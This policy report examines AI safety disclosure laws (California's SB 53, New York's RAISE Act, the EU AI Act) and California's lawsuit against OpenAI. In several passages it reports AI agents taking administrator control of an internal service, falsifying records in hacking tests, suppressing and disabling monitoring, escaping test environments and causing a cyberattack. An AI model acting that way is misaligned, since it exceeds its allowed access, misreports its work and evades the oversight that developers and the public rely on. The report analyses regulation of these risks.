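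SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which leaves less room for argument than a developer's own opinion of its model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had not published a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. But developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model. The legislature seems to have expected this problem, because it told California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

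### What a large developer must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of using models internally. The law does not specify the thresholds or the safeguards, but it requires the developer to comply with whatever it has published.

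The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which helps explain why a company might write a separate document for legal purposes.

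SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Anthropic's own policy sets an earlier deadline, requiring publication by the day a new version takes effect. SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. Almost eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

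The release report must come out no later than the model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card. If the law had applied in 2025, and the models were above the computing limit, Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's with Grok 4 would probably have been violations. Google's "experimental" label would have helped only if outsiders had received the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

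But the law requires only summaries. A developer doesn't have to state how many attempts a model had at a test, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, or what result would have changed the decision. It could comply with a few paragraphs that leave out most of what an expert needs.

The duty to report at release also doesn't cover models that a company never releases, such as the research model that caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. For these, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

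SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is somewhat stricter than Anthropic's policy, which has an open-ended list of reasons for redaction. Developers could still redact a great deal as trade secrets, but the state may later be able to compare the public version with the original.

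### Which incidents developers must report

A frontier developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
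- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

This definition would leave out many of the incidents of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so only the fourth kind of incident seems likely to apply. Agents did falsify some records during tests of hacking, not of deception, but OpenAI could dispute whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could repeatedly lose control of its agents without having to file an incident report with California, provided nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive it in this way.

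According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York uses the same wording for at least the last three kinds, but its deadline is 72 hours. The shorter deadline could matter. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of its internal services. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even with the earlier deadline, a regulator would have had to understand and act on the report within three days.

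The public will learn little directly from these incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary that combines the cases. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which companies had them.

### False statements and fines

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere belief is not enough without a reasonable basis. The exemption should usually protect a developer that honestly reports a flawed test, but may not protect one that ignores its own staff's warnings.

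A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it publishes a false statement, omits a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Even the smallest company in this group takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Several violations would cost more, and being found to have lied about safety could hurt a company more than the fine.

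The state also has to discover that a statement is false, and it will usually need help from someone inside the company. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees working on the risk of critical incidents who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

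SB 53 doesn't protect someone who trains models but has no responsibility for these risks, though California's general whistleblower law may. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so an employee who notices a false claim in a system card is much safer reporting it to the state than making it public.

### How New York, Illinois and Europe differ

New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law closely follows California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law uses the same computing threshold as California's and covers developers that make their models available in New York.

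The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. California has no such office. If developers' summaries turn out to be too thin, the New York office may be able to ask for more without a new law.

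| Law | What goes to the public | What goes only to a regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
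| The EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A summary of the training data and, where necessary, summaries of the framework and model reports | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois goes further on outside checking, with SB 315 requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Those audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law dropped them. A developer in California must still describe its approach to using outside assessors and how far they took part in a given assessment, but it could truthfully report that they took no part.

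The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, but companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act in another way.

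Under the code, developers give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards. They publish summaries only if these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. In California, developers give the public a shorter account than the AI Office receives.

Confidential reporting lets an official read about weapons tests and training methods that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish, and ask questions when an answer is vague. But customers can't use a confidential report to choose a careful developer, and outside experts like those at SecureBio can't point out a bad test they have never seen. If the AI Office accepts a weak argument, outsiders may never know. Confidential reporting depends on the regulator having enough capable staff, much as embedded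 evaluation depends on a small team.

The EU's penalties are large enough to matter. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can ask for a model to be withdrawn from the market. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

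### Auditors, the White House Accord and China

In September 2026, California also adopted SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws about AI auditors. They could make audits more credible without adding much to what developers must publish. That same month, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House Accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally binding (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), so a company that ignored it would break a promise to the president but would not face a fine under the accord.

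China regulates AI services more directly but requires little public evidence. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials publish lists of registered services, but the rules don't require companies to publish the assessments. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's finding that few Chinese releases come with published safety results. A Chinese developer may well have shown officials test results that nobody else has seen. The required tests mostly concern illegal or politically sensitive content, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

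### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks. The case may become an important test of what happens when a developer's public safety statements don't match its conduct.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53, but not SB 53 itself. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community or a large number of people. The title page therefore gives no basis for calling the lawsuit an SB 53 case. SB 53 could still play a part, because a state can use the ban on "unlawful"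 practices to enforce other statutes.

The older laws let the state seek more than fines, the only penalty SB 53 provides. IBTimes UK reports that California wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $50,000 for twenty misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of a million misled users. The state can also rely on statements made before SB 53 took effect. It alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while repeatedly assuring people that it had suitable safeguards.

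California argues that those assurances were misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but it failed to follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. This is the closest the case comes to addressing safety documents. The state will have a strong argument if it can show that OpenAI knowingly made specific false claims about isolation or monitoring. General statements about taking safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.

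According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents in more than 80 cases. IBTimes UK reports that the company disclosed these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. In a public statement, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that there were 80 similar attacks.

The state also complains that OpenAI has told it little. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint describes the response as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to get details that a voluntary report would probably also omit.

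OpenAI disputes that it hid its problems. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. These points are relevant to how OpenAI behaved after the attack, but they don't answer the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading, and no court has ruled on any of this.

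A state can challenge safety claims without a special AI law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT under its deceptive trade practices law and alleged fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times the amount in California's suit and a hundredth of the maximum under SB 53.

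### Does liability make reports more truthful or just vaguer?

The case for liability is that a developer has more reason to check a claim before publishing it if a false one can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a public finding of dishonesty. Its lawyers will ask the safety team for evidence, and the safety team can cite that request to resist pressure for a more flattering report.

But the same lawyers may recommend deleting the claim. The law firm Davis Polk warns that SB 53 turns a published framework into "an additional source of compliance risk", because the developer must do what it has described. Vague promises carry less of this risk, since a promise to "respond appropriately" to a severe alert is much harder to break than a promise to pause the test within 30 minutes.

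The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that unclear wording in a safety framework can help the developer that wrote it. A clearer rule would have required OpenAI to show that it had the safeguards against misalignment or admit that it didn't. OpenAI wrote the disputed passage before SB 53 became law, so it was not trying to avoid liability under that law, but the next company to draft a framework will know that vague wording can help.

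California's lawsuit gives developers another reason to be cautious about what they publish. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI could have kept both to itself. The state is using the admissions as evidence and is not asking the court to punish OpenAI for making them, but that distinction may not reassure a company worried about legal risk.

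There is some evidence of what developers did before and after SB 53 took effect, though nobody appears to have compared their documents systematically.

| Document | Before January 2026 | After January 2026 | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Fixed triggers for testing and a general promise to pause | More flexible tests, fewer firm promises and much fuller risk reports | Competition, and tests that went out of date |
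| OpenAI's frameworks | One main framework | A separate legal framework from May, with new practices described in blog posts | Different legal definitions, and an unfinished rewrite |
| OpenAI's system cards | No card for GPT-4.1 | The GPT-5.3-Codex card admitted weak internal monitoring and unclear rules | Greater dangers to report, and a wish to prepare a defence |

The first two rows are consistent with the fear that liability makes promises vaguer, and the third suggests that liability doesn't stop companies from admitting problems, but all three changes have other plausible causes. Separate legal documents matter because a developer that puts its minimum legal duties in one document and its more ambitious promises in another could argue that it must comply only with the first. Breaking a promise in the second might then be legal, though a false statement there could still be illegal.

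A day after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an update to its S-1 share-sale filing reversed the card's answer on the automated-research threshold. The new answer was more alarming, and it appeared in the document with stricter liability. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over a material error or omission in an S-1 without proving that it meant to deceive them.

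This is only one case, and the later decision rested on expected progress. Still, a legal difference between the S-1 and a system card may explain the result. A company selling shares can be liable for omitting something important as well as for stating something false, so vagueness protects it less. SB 53 penalizes missing documents and misleading statements, but it requires so little detail that a developer can often omit an awkward fact and still comply.

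Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying the facts a report must contain, such as how many agents escaped a test environment in the past six months. New York's new office might be able to require such facts through its rules. It would also need to set a minimum standard of monitoring, because otherwise the companies that barely investigate would report the lowest numbers.
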